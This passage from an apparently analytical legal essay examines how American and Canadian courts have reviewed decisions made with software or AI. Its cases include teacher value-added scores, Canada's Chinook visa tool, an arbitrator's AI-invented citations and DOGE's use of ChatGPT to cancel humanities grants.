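The two sides settled in October 2017, so no appeals court reviewed Smith's reasoning. Loewus's (2017) *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* reports that the district paid $237,000 in legal fees and agreed to stop using "unverifiable" scores to dismiss teachers. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced the company. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the union's national organization, specifies that the ban applies as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. The district could in principle return to value-added scoring with a model that teachers could check, though the local union's president said no contractor was willing or able to meet the judge's standard.

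Texas was moving away from the scores anyway. In May 2017, ATPE, a Texas teachers' association, reported a settlement in which the state agreed to stop requiring districts to use four specific measures of pupil growth, including value-added data (ATPE, 2017).

### Teachers scored on other people's subjects

Other courts had upheld uses of value-added scores that were harder to defend than Houston's. Florida's model used English and mathematics tests, so it could not directly score art or music teachers. Districts instead judged these teachers by their pupils' results in English and mathematics, or by results across the whole school, including pupils they had never taught.

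Seven teachers and three teachers' associations sued. In *Cook v. Bennett* (2015), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, acknowledged that the system had produced some unfair results and might be a poor way to improve teaching. The teachers still lost because officials could reasonably have believed that a good teacher raises results throughout a school, a point the teachers' lawyers had conceded at the hearing.

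Theresa Wagner, a physical education teacher in Tennessee, got high marks from classroom observers. But one year her school's overall value-added score fell from 5, the top score, to 1. Her own rating dropped from 5 to 3, and she lost her chance of a bonus. In *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), Judge Aleta Trauger of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee wrote that a policy can be legally "rational" without being sensible, effective or supported by evidence. She thought it would be irrational to rate teachers on whether the local baseball team had a winning season. But a physical education teacher might make pupils healthier and more attentive in other lessons, so Trauger dismissed the claims against the state and the Nashville school authorities.

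*Trout v. Knox County Board of Education* (2016), unlike the other two cases, concerned how well the model scored the teachers it was designed for. It came before another federal judge in Tennessee, Harry Mattice. Two teachers objected that the state could label someone below average with only 68% statistical confidence, when researchers usually want 95%. Mattice replied that he could decide a civil trial on a 51% likelihood, so 68% must be rational. The comparison is weak because a confidence level describes how a statistical method performs over many uses, while a judge's 51% is the probability that a particular claim is true. Still, the rationality test is so lenient that the state would probably have won without the comparison.

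Like the Houston teachers, the teachers in *Trout* complained that they could not see the test data behind their scores. They lost because Mattice held that federal due process did not protect the bonuses at stake, which were worth up to $2,000. Most of the Houston union's members, by contrast, had a protected interest in keeping their jobs.

### Why one New York teacher won

Sheri Lederman had taught in Great Neck, New York, since 1997. For 2012–13 the state gave her fourth-grade teaching 14 out of 20 points for pupil growth, which counted as "effective". The next year she received 1 point and an "ineffective" rating. According to Education Week (2016), New York ranked each pupil's progress against that of pupils with similar earlier results, which is not strictly a value-added score. The state still compared each pupil with a prediction.

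Lederman asked a state trial court to cancel the score, and Justice Roger McDonough did so in *Matter of Lederman v. King* (2016). Under New York law, he had to decide whether the state had acted "without sound basis in reason or regard to the facts". This standard was still hard for Lederman to meet, but unlike the judges in Florida and Tennessee, McDonough had to examine the evidence about a particular score.

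In both years, about two-thirds of Lederman's pupils met the state's standards, roughly twice the state average. One of them had scored 394 in third-grade mathematics, at the top of the range, and the model predicted 399 for fourth grade. The pupil got two of 66 questions wrong and scored 377, for which Lederman received 27 points out of 100. Her experts argued that the tests left such pupils almost no room to show growth. They also objected that the state fixed the share of teachers rated "ineffective" at 7% in advance, so some would get that rating even if every pupil in New York improved.

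The state had a reasonable answer to part of Lederman's case. High scores do not necessarily mean high growth, and 26 of her 32 pupils had done less well than similar pupils elsewhere. An economist from the firm that built the model also compared her with the 100 teachers whose pupils were most like hers, and found that only three were rated ineffective. McDonough thought the comparison was not detailed enough for him to analyze. He relied most on the fixed percentages, but he also gave weight to the fall in her score from 14 to 1 with similar classes, which the state had not explained. The following year Lederman was rated "effective" again.

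The score of Wagner's school had fallen just as steeply as Lederman's, so the size of the drop does not explain why Lederman won. Under the rational-basis test, Wagner's evidence could hardly matter, and Judge Trauger dismissed most of her case before either side had to produce any. Lederman's judge could weigh statements from seven experts, her principal and her superintendent against two from the state's side. Like the 2001 ruling against EPA's fuel forecasts, her win rested on an unexplained mismatch.

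The ruling cancelled only one score. McDonough did not rule on the model itself because the state had already suspended its use in employment decisions for four years and created an appeal process. Education Week described the case as apparently the first in which a court sided with a teacher in a dispute over evaluation methods.

### How courts review a principal's classroom visit

New York judges apply the same arbitrary-and-capricious test to ratings based on classroom observation, and they usually uphold them. In *Matter of Richards v Board of Educ* (2014), a principal gave an unsatisfactory rating for the year to a probationary teacher who had taken over a class in November. A trial judge cancelled the rating, but the appeals court restored it because three written reports of classroom visits described poor class management and engagement. The court did not discuss whether another observer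 would have agreed with the principal, but it had little reason to, because Richards had complained mainly about missing meetings and a lack of support.

When courts overturn observation ratings, it is often because the school gave the teacher too little chance to improve. Patrick Smith, a social studies teacher, was rated "ineffective" based on five classroom visits and a score from a growth model. In *Smith v City of New York* (2019), the judge cancelled the rating because three of the visits came within five weeks, and the last took place before Smith had received the written report on the previous one. The judge never assessed the growth score, although Smith argued that an assistant principal had led the class for much of the year.

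In Houston, too, a Texas appeals court accepted a principal's observations that a teacher had struggled to supervise her class in the 1996–97 school year, and upheld her dismissal. The court found it enough that the record contained a "reasonable basis" for the decision.

These judges did not ask for an error rate or for proof that the principal's ratings were repeatable, which suggests they scrutinized the EVAAS calculation more closely than human opinion. But a teacher can question a principal at a hearing. She can also request a second appraisal by someone else under Section 21.352 of the Texas Education Code, while Houston would not rerun a mistaken EVAAS score. Smith's rule about checking results came from a drug-test case, so it does not apply only to algorithms.

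In *Trout*, Mattice treated evaluation scores and classroom observation alike on the narrower question of whether a method is rational. One teacher's score reflected only 22 of his 142 pupils, but Mattice noted that observation also covers only part of a teacher's work, and that nobody could call it irrational.

Classroom observations can also be inconsistent. When the state education agency reviewed a later Houston evaluation plan, it warned that unclear scoring of short classroom visits "may lead to calibration issues", according to Houston Public Media.

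## Canadian decisions prepared with software or AI

The American rulings on risk scores, care budgets and teacher ratings are hard to compare because each concerned a different tool under a different legal test. Canada's Federal Court, which reviews decisions by federal officials, has repeatedly considered one program, Chinook, under one test, and it reviewed immigration decisions long before Chinook existed. Its cases are therefore the best available check on the prediction that scrutiny stays the same.

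### What Chinook does

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) developed Chinook in 2018 to handle a growing number of applications for temporary visas. The program, which runs in Microsoft Excel, takes information such as age and marital status from the department's case database and lays it out in columns, so that officers do not have to click through a series of screens. It also offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt to each applicant. Officers can still open the original documents.

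The department denies that Chinook is AI. It says the program contains no decision-making algorithms and never recommends a result, according to *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026). *AI on trial* (Green, 2026) quotes Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, as saying that the program nonetheless changes how officers see the information and helps to draft their decisions.

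Chinook is simpler than Idaho's budget formula, which calculated an answer. IRCC has other tools that come closer to AI, including one that sorts applications by complexity before an officer opens them. According to Prehar's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, it appears to approve the eligibility of low-complexity applicants automatically and send the rest to officers. But most of the litigation is about Chinook, so the rulings are weaker evidence about AI than their wording sometimes suggests.

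### *Haghshenas* and the rule that AI is irrelevant

Canadian judges usually ask whether an official's decision was reasonable. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 decision in *Vavilov*, the official's reasons must be intelligible and justify the result in light of the evidence and the law. This standard is close to American arbitrary-and-capricious review.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an officer refused a work permit. The applicant argued that Chinook, which he described as Microsoft's artificial intelligence, had produced the decision, and he questioned the program's reliability. Prehar notes that the government did not rebut this account and that nobody briefed the court on how Chinook worked. Justice Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input. He held that courts should uphold or set aside a decision based on its reasonableness, "whether or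 not artificial intelligence was used", and that "to hold otherwise would elevate process over substance".

Brown called the use of AI irrelevant because an officer had made the decision and because judicial review concerns only whether a decision was fair and reasonable. The first reason is a finding of fact, so *Haghshenas* does not settle what happens when software makes the decision. The second goes further than the case required, since Brown dismissed as irrelevant a tool that nobody had explained to him.

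Prehar believes the government had been settling many Chinook challenges and chose to fight this one as a test case. If so, the early rulings may overrepresent weak challenges.

In *Raja v. Canada*, decided later in 2023, the applicant argued that Chinook produced notes too quickly for a proper assessment. Justice Shirzad Ahmed rejected this because the applicant had no evidence that the program had made the officer overlook anything important. In *Safarian v. Canada*, also decided later that year, the applicant challenged the reasons for the refusal. The officer's notes consisted largely of stock sentences that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond wrote that stock wording is not objectionable in itself, but he set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical on the facts.

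In *Khosravi v. Canada*, decided the same week, Grammond found that an officer had not properly considered an applicant's study plan. He said he did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives an officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

### What Fatemah Mehrara asked to see

Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian, ran a production business until the COVID-19 pandemic halted it. She was admitted to a master's program in management in Canada, which she planned to use to build a new business, and applied for visas for herself and her son. An officer refused the visas, doubting that she would go home afterward. According to the file notes, the officer processed the application "with the assistance of Chinook 3+".

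In *Mehrara v. Canada*, the Federal Court (2024) considered the most detailed challenge to the program so far. Mehrara's lawyer filed a 1,105-page affidavit by Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches automation in government. Justice Michael Battista admitted it as background but gave no weight to the parts that argued the law. Mehrara claimed that Chinook had restricted the officer's discretion and that the official record was incomplete without the material the program had produced. She asked for three things:

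- **Working notes.** These are reminders that an officer types while going through a file, and the user manual compares them to a "post-it note". Battista held that the officer's final reasons replace them. He thought an officer's passing thoughts were marginally relevant at most, and that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine them.
- **Risk indicators.** These warn officers about trends that the department has detected. A separate program searches past applications linked to problems such as misrepresentation, builds patterns from them and scans new applications for a match. Battista accepted that this could raise concerns about bias, although there was evidence of safeguards between that program and Chinook. But Mehrara's file had no risk indicator, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were.
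- **The spreadsheet.** It combined the working notes and any risk indicators with information already in the department's database. Battista found no evidence that it generated anything new, such as statistics.

Battista held that what belongs in the record depends on the error the applicant alleges. Mehrara mainly argued that the officer's reasons did not fit the evidence, which Battista could decide by reading both. He called the argument about the officer's discretion speculative. It relied partly on an untested estimate of how little time the officer had for each file, which the government disputed.

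Mehrara also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that an officer has considered all the evidence. Battista kept this presumption, which is similar to the American presumption of regularity, citing a ruling from the 1990s. He added that it should not be hard to overcome when the missing evidence is important, because the officer's reasons will reveal the omission.

The refusal of Mehrara's application had such gaps. The officer wrote that taking her son to Canada would weaken Mehrara's ties to Iran, but did not explain why, given that her husband was staying behind. Battista quoted an earlier ruling that this logic would exclude everyone who travels with a family member. The officer also doubted that a management degree was a logical step for Mehrara, although her study plan explained in detail how it would help her run a business. Battista held that the officer had to explain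 why she preferred her own conclusion to that evidence, citing a case from 2017, the year before IRCC developed Chinook. He sent both applications to a different officer.

Mehrara's win is good evidence for equal treatment, because Battista applied rules that judges had developed for officers working without Chinook. Under those rules, she also had no access to anything Chinook had produced.

Battista ended by warning that IRCC's practice of deleting all material generated by its processing technology every day "may not reflect best practice", especially when a file has risk indicators. He had already explained that if an applicant obtains an order for relevant documents that no longer exist, the judge should take their absence into account when deciding whether the government has justified its decision. An applicant with a risk indicator on file could base a case on that passage.

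### A demand for "clear evidence"

Later applicants have not managed to do so. In *Espinosa Cotacachi v. Canada*, decided after *Mehrara*, a woman argued that an officer must have relied on software because he had refused her and her relatives in similar words. The court replied that the family had submitted the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying.

In *Pjetracaj v. Canada* (2025), the applicant could not show that the officer had used Chinook at all. The judge added that using Chinook does not make a decision unfair or unreasonable "in itself and without clear evidence". A commentary on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, suggests that this requirement of clear evidence may be becoming a new standard of proof, and that applicants may need to hire computer experts to meet it.

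The same court expects more openness from lawyers than from officials. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), an applicant's lawyer relied on a legal research tool that produced nonexistent cases, and disclosed this only after the court had asked several times. According to Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, the associate judge accepted generative AI as a legitimate tool but held that lawyers must disclose its use and check what it produces. Lawyers owe the court a duty of candor, and the court must be able to rely on what they file. Officials, whose deliberations are normally confidential, have no matching duty to tell the court how they used a program.

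### Proving an effect that applicants cannot see

The legal scholar Paul Daly concludes in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Administrative Law Matters) that people challenging a decision are entitled to learn "not much at all" about the technology behind it. As he reads *Mehrara*, officials need not give the court more detail unless their reasons suggest that they used technology in a way that casts doubt on the decision. He notes that this matches the general rule protecting officials' deliberations. He therefore thinks judicial review is a poor way to find out how government uses technology, and advises skeptics to focus on access-to-information requests and new legislation.

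Karas describes the main objection to the current approach as a "black box" problem, in which applicants must show how a tool affected their case but often cannot get the information to do so. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, says in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that the records applicants can obtain have no simple note of whether automated sorting played a part.

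Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who represented Mehrara, told the same outlet that she has seen risk indicators mentioned only a handful of times in thousands of refusal files. She cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary visa application. She worries that officers look for reasons to refuse a file once software has marked it as high-risk. If that happens, the refusal may still have coherent reasons, and the applicant will have no evidence that the software influenced it.

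The same could be said of an officer who privately dislikes applicants from a certain country but writes careful reasons. Courts have never demanded a record of such thoughts. Software does create a temporary record, which the department chooses to delete. Keeping that record would be much easier for the government than documenting an officer's thoughts, which is a fair argument for holding software to a stricter standard.

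Legislation could lighten that burden. In *Ewert*, a statute required accurate information, so the prisoner had to prove only that the prison service had failed to check its tools, not that his risk scores were wrong. None of the Chinook rulings rested on a comparable duty. A Treasury Board directive already requires federal departments to publish impact assessments for automated decision systems. Scassa told Green that the label "AI" starts to matter once binding rules like these depend on it. Until then, judges can avoid deciding whether Chinook is AI by looking only at fairness.

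### A refusal with someone else's job in it

In February 2026 IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of aging who was doing postdoctoral research at McMaster University. IRCC wrote in its refusal letter that her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. It described those duties as wiring control circuits, building robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that Adé had never done any of this work or mentioned it in her application.

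The letter also included a notice that the department had used generative AI in processing the application and that an officer had verified everything the AI generated. The Toronto Star, which broke the story in March, believed this was the first refusal in which IRCC acknowledged using generative AI. According to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026), whose headline misstates Adé's nationality, the department said that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role in it.

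These statements are hard to reconcile with IRCC's policy. Its briefing note for ministers, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, states that the department does not allow tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making on client applications". The department may distinguish processing an application from deciding it, but Adé's refusal shows why that distinction may fail. If an officer decides from an incorrect summary, the tool has affected the decision even if the officer chose the outcome.

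Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file, so she did not need a judge to overturn the refusal. Neither Powell nor the Peoples Gazette reports whether she then received permanent residence. She would probably have won in court without proving anything about AI, because reasons that describe another occupation cannot justify a decision about an immunologist, whether the error came from software or from an officer mixing up two paper files.

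If the officer had relied on an AI summary that left out one of her real duties, the mistake would have been harder to catch, because the letter might have looked like an ordinary judgment about her experience.

### The arbitrator's invented authorities

In April 2026, a Quebec judge treated the use of AI as a reason to overturn an arbitrator's decision. A care home operator, Centre de Santé Osman, had claimed about $1.2 million from a public health authority for beds it had made available but could not fill for almost two years. Their agreement required written notice of any dispute within 90 days, but the operator gave notice nearly three years after the authority's final refusal. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late. The operator and its trade association asked a court to annul his award.

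In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan had much less power than the judges in the visa cases. Quebec law does not let a court annul an award for being unreasonable or legally wrong. Sheehan also rejected the argument that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy, noting that an appeals court had upheld a similar notice requirement, so he let Jeanniot's conclusion about the deadline stand.

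A court can annul an award, however, if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure. Sheehan reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. He added that writing reasons is part of deciding, because judges often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Arbitrators may use research assistants, clerks and AI tools, but they may not hand over the decision.

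The evidence that Jeanniot had used AI came from his citations. He had relied on an article that nobody could find, and on three court decisions and an arbitration award that did not exist. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The health authority argued that the judge needed expert evidence to conclude that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan answered that the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, was enough.

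Sheehan intervened because the invented sources were the only legal authorities supporting Jeanniot's own reasoning. Jeanniot cited the other cases in the award only when summarizing the parties' arguments. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority as arbitrator and failed to check the result, and that a closer look at the law might have changed Jeanniot's mind. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

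Sheehan also limited his ruling, saying that an award with a few wrong references, or one that an arbitrator drafted with some help from AI, might survive. So might a reasonable decision by an official, because a court reviewing it would apply a different test. The health authority had cited *Haghshenas* and *Pjetracaj*, but Sheehan distinguished them because the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision. Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award* (2026) calls his ruling the first in Canada on AI use by a decision-maker instead of a party, which is true only if Chinook does not count as AI.

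The ruling partly supports the prediction that courts scrutinize AI-assisted judgments more closely. If Jeanniot had misread five real cases, the award would have stood. But the rule against delegation is older than AI, and Sheehan took it from cases about people, including one on arbitrators who discuss an undecided case with outsiders. He might well have annulled an award written by a friend of the arbitrator. AI changed how the delegation was proved, since the invented citations let him infer that AI had written the reasons.

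In *Horvath v. Canada*, a November 2026 case, the Federal Court dealt with an invented authority that nobody had blamed on AI. A refugee board had taken away a man's refugee status because of a harassment conviction in Hungary. Its decision quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian judges had consistently counted criminal harassment among the serious crimes that rule out refugee status. Justice Angus Grant found that his court had never written this, according to *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026). He said he would have overlooked a missing citation for a real ruling, but this quotation settled the main question in the case. He sent the case back to the board, citing other errors as well.

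The man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, does not think the board used AI and blames the quotation on carelessness. The board says it tells its members not to use AI to write decisions. Grant called it "completely unclear" where the quotation had come from, and he did not need to find out, because he could overturn the decision for its faulty reasons. But Sheehan had no power to correct Jeanniot's reasons, so he could annul the award only by finding that Jeanniot had not done the reasoning himself.

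## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

Visa applicants in Canada could find out very little about software's role in their refusals. A group of American scholars whose grants were cancelled in 2025 found out much more, because the government had to disclose the question an official had typed into ChatGPT and the answers. The scholars won their case in May 2026, but the judge did not base her ruling on the poor quality of those answers.

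### The usual review

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds books, archives, exhibitions and teaching in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Panels of outside scholars normally review applications first, and staff then make recommendations. The National Council on the Humanities, 26 private citizens whom the president appoints for their knowledge of or commitment to the field, then advises the agency's chairperson. The chairperson makes the final decision and has followed the Council's advice more than 90% of the time.

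Before April 2025, NEH almost never cancelled a grant it had awarded. Adam Wolfson, who has worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of cancellations, and in those cases the recipient had broken the terms of the grant. Then, between April 1 and 3, more than 1,400 recipients got letters cancelling grants worth over $100 million. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years were left in place.

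The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and two other scholarly associations sued, as did the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees. One of the grantees, Elizabeth Kadetsky, was writing a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. She said NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university job to write it.

### A question with a 120-character answer

In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and "gender ideology". NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable.

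On March 12 they got unrequested help from Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body that President Trump created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had any experience with grants or the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

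For each grant that NEH staff had marked as not applicable, Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to "respond factually in less than 120 characters" and to begin with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications or the reviewers' assessments.

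Some of the answers were absurd:

- One scholar was studying how the plastics industry had persuaded cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT labelled the project DEI because it showed the industry's influence on municipal officials.
- A foundation in Albany, New York, wanted to restore the city's oldest surviving building from the Dutch colonial period. ChatGPT's reason was that the work would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture.
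- The Boston Symphony Orchestra wanted to digitize recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979. Here the reason was that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity, equity and inclusion.

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred and supplied the answers the two men wanted. She cited no technical evidence, and ChatGPT did answer "No" about some grants. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the other answers, since almost any project about people or culture relates to diversity "at all".

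### What the acting chairman knew

Michael McDonald, then NEH's acting chairman, received lists of grants with a column headed "DEI Rationale". Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the entries, and he testified that he had not known. He also testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him some of the rationales, he agreed that they were not sound. For example, ChatGPT had described a project to digitize old books with movable flaps as "promoting inclusivity", which McDonald said mischaracterized the grant.

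McDonald had noticed problems at the time. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that if the rationale for a project showed no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling it, but he added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox sent the letters from an email address outside NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

### What the judgment rests on

McMahon, who sits on the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial, on three grounds.

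Congress gave legal power over the grants to NEH's chairperson, not to DOGE. Courts rarely accept a claim that an official act was "ultra vires", meaning done without legal authority, when it is brought outside the Administrative Procedure Act. Normally the challenger must show that an agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition. McMahon thought the plaintiffs had met this standard because no statute let DOGE decide anything about NEH grants. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". McDonald testified that he had been the "final decider", but his email contradicted this, and he could not explain why some grants had survived.

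McMahon also held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment. The government may choose its own message, and Congress may limit what it pays for, but when Congress sets up a program to fund other people's speech, officials may not withdraw the money because they dislike the views expressed. NEH grants fund private speech, and the agency's terms require a notice that the views in a funded work are not necessarily NEH's. McMahon held that DEI is a viewpoint and called the case "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". She also held that cancelling grants because the Biden administration had awarded them was a separate violation.

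In this ruling, the violation was singling out grants for ideas the officials thought they contained, so Fox would have lost even if ChatGPT had labelled every grant correctly.

Finally, the officials had denied the grantees equal protection by using race, ethnicity, religion, sex and similar traits as reasons to cancel their grants. Courts almost never allow the government to use race this way. In hundreds of cases, McMahon found, ChatGPT's explanation showed that such a trait was the only reason for the label. It answered "Yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but "No" for a program serving veterans in West Texas, because "this initiative focuses on veterans". Defending the label on a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans during Reconstruction, Fox testified, "It's focused on a singular race."

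This third ground may be the easiest to attack on appeal. Most of the labels described a project's subject, not the grant holder's race or sex, and the government argued that it had not classified anyone by a protected trait. McMahon thought the evidence flatly contradicted that argument.

### The claim nobody decided

The plaintiffs also argued that the mass cancellation was arbitrary and capricious, because officials had not considered the grants individually. McMahon did not rule on this claim. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders suggesting that many challenges to cancelled grants under the Administrative Procedure Act belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government and mostly awards money. The Authors Guild conceded that these orders appeared to rule out its claim under the Act, but kept the right to raise it on appeal. Since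 the plaintiffs could get the same relief on the other grounds, McMahon decided to wait for the Supreme Court to settle the question.

It is therefore wrong to cite the case as holding that the use of ChatGPT was arbitrary and capricious. The mistake is easy to make because that claim appears on the second page of the opinion, among the plaintiffs' arguments. In an earlier ruling, McMahon had also found the claim likely to succeed, but only to the extent that it rested on the First Amendment violation. CBS News reported the three actual grounds, and SDNY Blog's summary, *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*, also described the cancellations as unconstitutional and beyond DOGE's powers.

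The plaintiffs had good reason not to depend on the arbitrary-and-capricious claim. Waldman (2025) reported in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* that in June 2025 a judge called the directives behind cuts at the National Institutes of Health "arbitrary and capricious" and ordered the agency to restore some of the grants. The Supreme Court then suspended the part of his ruling that covered the cancellations and left in place only the part about the agency's internal guidance.

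ChatGPT's mistakes would have mattered much more under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, because an undefined term and a few lines of description would have been hard to defend as reasons for cancelling a grant, even if no chatbot had been used.

### Whose classifications they were

The government's lawyers argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context in the grant descriptions and to "inform" the rationales. McMahon took them to be blaming ChatGPT for any discrimination. She compared this to the excuse "The devil made me do it", a catchphrase of the comedian Flip Wilson.

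McMahon rejected the argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the test that a grant had to pass. Fox had copied the answers word for word into the spreadsheets he used to select grants. He called them an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. When officials adopt AI-generated labels as part of an official action, McMahon held, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She pointed out that lawyers who file briefs with invented citations could make the same excuse, but courts punish them anyway.

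This rule is no stricter than the one for human help. If Fox had asked an intern to label the grants and copied the intern's notes, the government could not have blamed the intern. McMahon also did not say that officials must check an AI tool's output before using it. She cited the lack of checking as evidence that DOGE had adopted the answers, but checking would not have made the cancellations lawful. Fox testified that he agreed with several of the labels, which weakened the government's position.

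The Quebec judge who annulled an arbitrator's award a month earlier treated AI as taking the arbitrator's place. In the NEH case, Fox and Cavanaugh took the decision-maker's place, and McMahon treated ChatGPT as their tool. Her ruling therefore does not settle what happens when the proper official lets a chatbot decide.

### What the emails and depositions showed

Grantees learned little from their letters about why their grants had been cancelled. In one version, Fox told them that NEH was moving its money "in a new direction in furtherance of the President's agenda" and that they had materially failed to comply with their grant agreements. He did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

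The government first gave the court 27 documents as the administrative record. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this could not be everything the officials had considered, since it contained "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected for termination". She ordered the government to complete the record and let the plaintiffs question officials under oath. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which first revealed the use of ChatGPT. She concluded that the government had not searched for documents in good faith, and that the court had been misled about whether the original record was complete.

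A court that saw only the 27 documents and applied the presumption of regularity would have assumed that the official whom Congress had put in charge made the decision, because the letters carried his name. The plaintiffs needed McDonald's email and the officials' testimony to show otherwise. Fox had also told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh admitted under oath that nobody at the White House had applied pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

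ACLS and its fellow plaintiffs filed this evidence with their request for judgment in March 2026. They could quote the prompt because Fox had kept his work in spreadsheets. Canada's immigration department, by contrast, deletes everything its Chinook program generates each day. The American officials had also used Signal, a messaging app that automatically deleted some of their messages. McMahon declined to penalize the government for the lost messages because the plaintiffs had won without them and had not proved that anyone meant to hide evidence. If Fox had left the ChatGPT exchanges in a chat window and later erased them, the plaintiffs might have had the labels without knowing their source.

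McMahon ordered so much disclosure because the file lacked any explanation. AI was not the reason, since the government had not yet revealed that Fox used ChatGPT. An equally thin file from officials who had read every grant themselves should have led to the same order.

### The same cuts without ChatGPT

Fox and Cavanaugh would probably have lost even if they had made the cuts without AI. The best evidence is McMahon's preliminary ruling in 2025, which she made before she knew they had used ChatGPT. She found that the plaintiffs were likely to win on the First Amendment and suspended the cancellations. At that point she did not think they had shown that DOGE had exceeded its powers. She changed her mind after emails and testimony showed who had really made the decisions, and that evidence would have existed even if they had not used ChatGPT.

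The grants that never got a DEI label support the same conclusion. The officials put about 1,477 grants on their cancellation lists, and McMahon counted 1,057 that they had cancelled as DEI. The holders of the remaining 400 or so also won, because DOGE had no authority and because officials had targeted the grants as Biden's.

Fox's keyword list would have caused legal trouble even without ChatGPT. McMahon treated words like "Tribal" and "Gay" as explicit classifications, and anyone could have run that search in a spreadsheet. She also counted the human ratings by NEH's own staff as part of the same unconstitutional effort.

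McMahon relied on two rulings about funding cuts in which officials had chosen the targets by name or by place. In one, a judge struck down a presidential order to stop funding NPR and PBS, broadcasters the president had accused of bias. In the other, a judge rejected the Energy Department's cancellation of grants to recipients in Democratic-leaning states. As she describes them, neither ruling depended on software.

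The government might have fared better if McDonald had chosen the grants himself. The plaintiffs would then have lost their argument about authority, though not the one about viewpoint. McMahon also said that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants, and that NEH may still act against individual grants on lawful grounds.

ChatGPT made the plaintiffs' case easier to prove. An official who cancels a grant because it concerns Black history will rarely write that down, but ChatGPT gave Fox a short written reason for each grant, and many named a race, a religion or a sex. Without these reasons, the equal protection claim would have rested mainly on the keyword list and Fox's testimony. The answers also made the government look foolish. McMahon spent two pages on the silliest labels, and joked that an exhibit about whaling might count as DEI if the whales were "marginalized".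 Some of these projects might have escaped the DEI label if a person had read the descriptions, but DOGE cancelled hundreds of grants without that label, so the Boston Pops recordings might have been cancelled anyway.

The case is therefore fairly strong evidence that courts treat AI-assisted and human judgments alike, at least where officials acted for a reason the Constitution forbids. It is weaker evidence about how courts treat an AI tool that officials use for a lawful purpose but that makes mistakes, because the court did not decide the claim that would have raised that question.

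### The appeal

McMahon declared the cancellations void, ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from cancelling the same grants again for similar reasons. She did not order it to pay anyone. A grantee who wants the money may need to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims.

By November 2026 the case was before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, presents the appeal as a question of equal protection in its summary, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. According to the summary, the DOGE officials ran no similar searches for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual".

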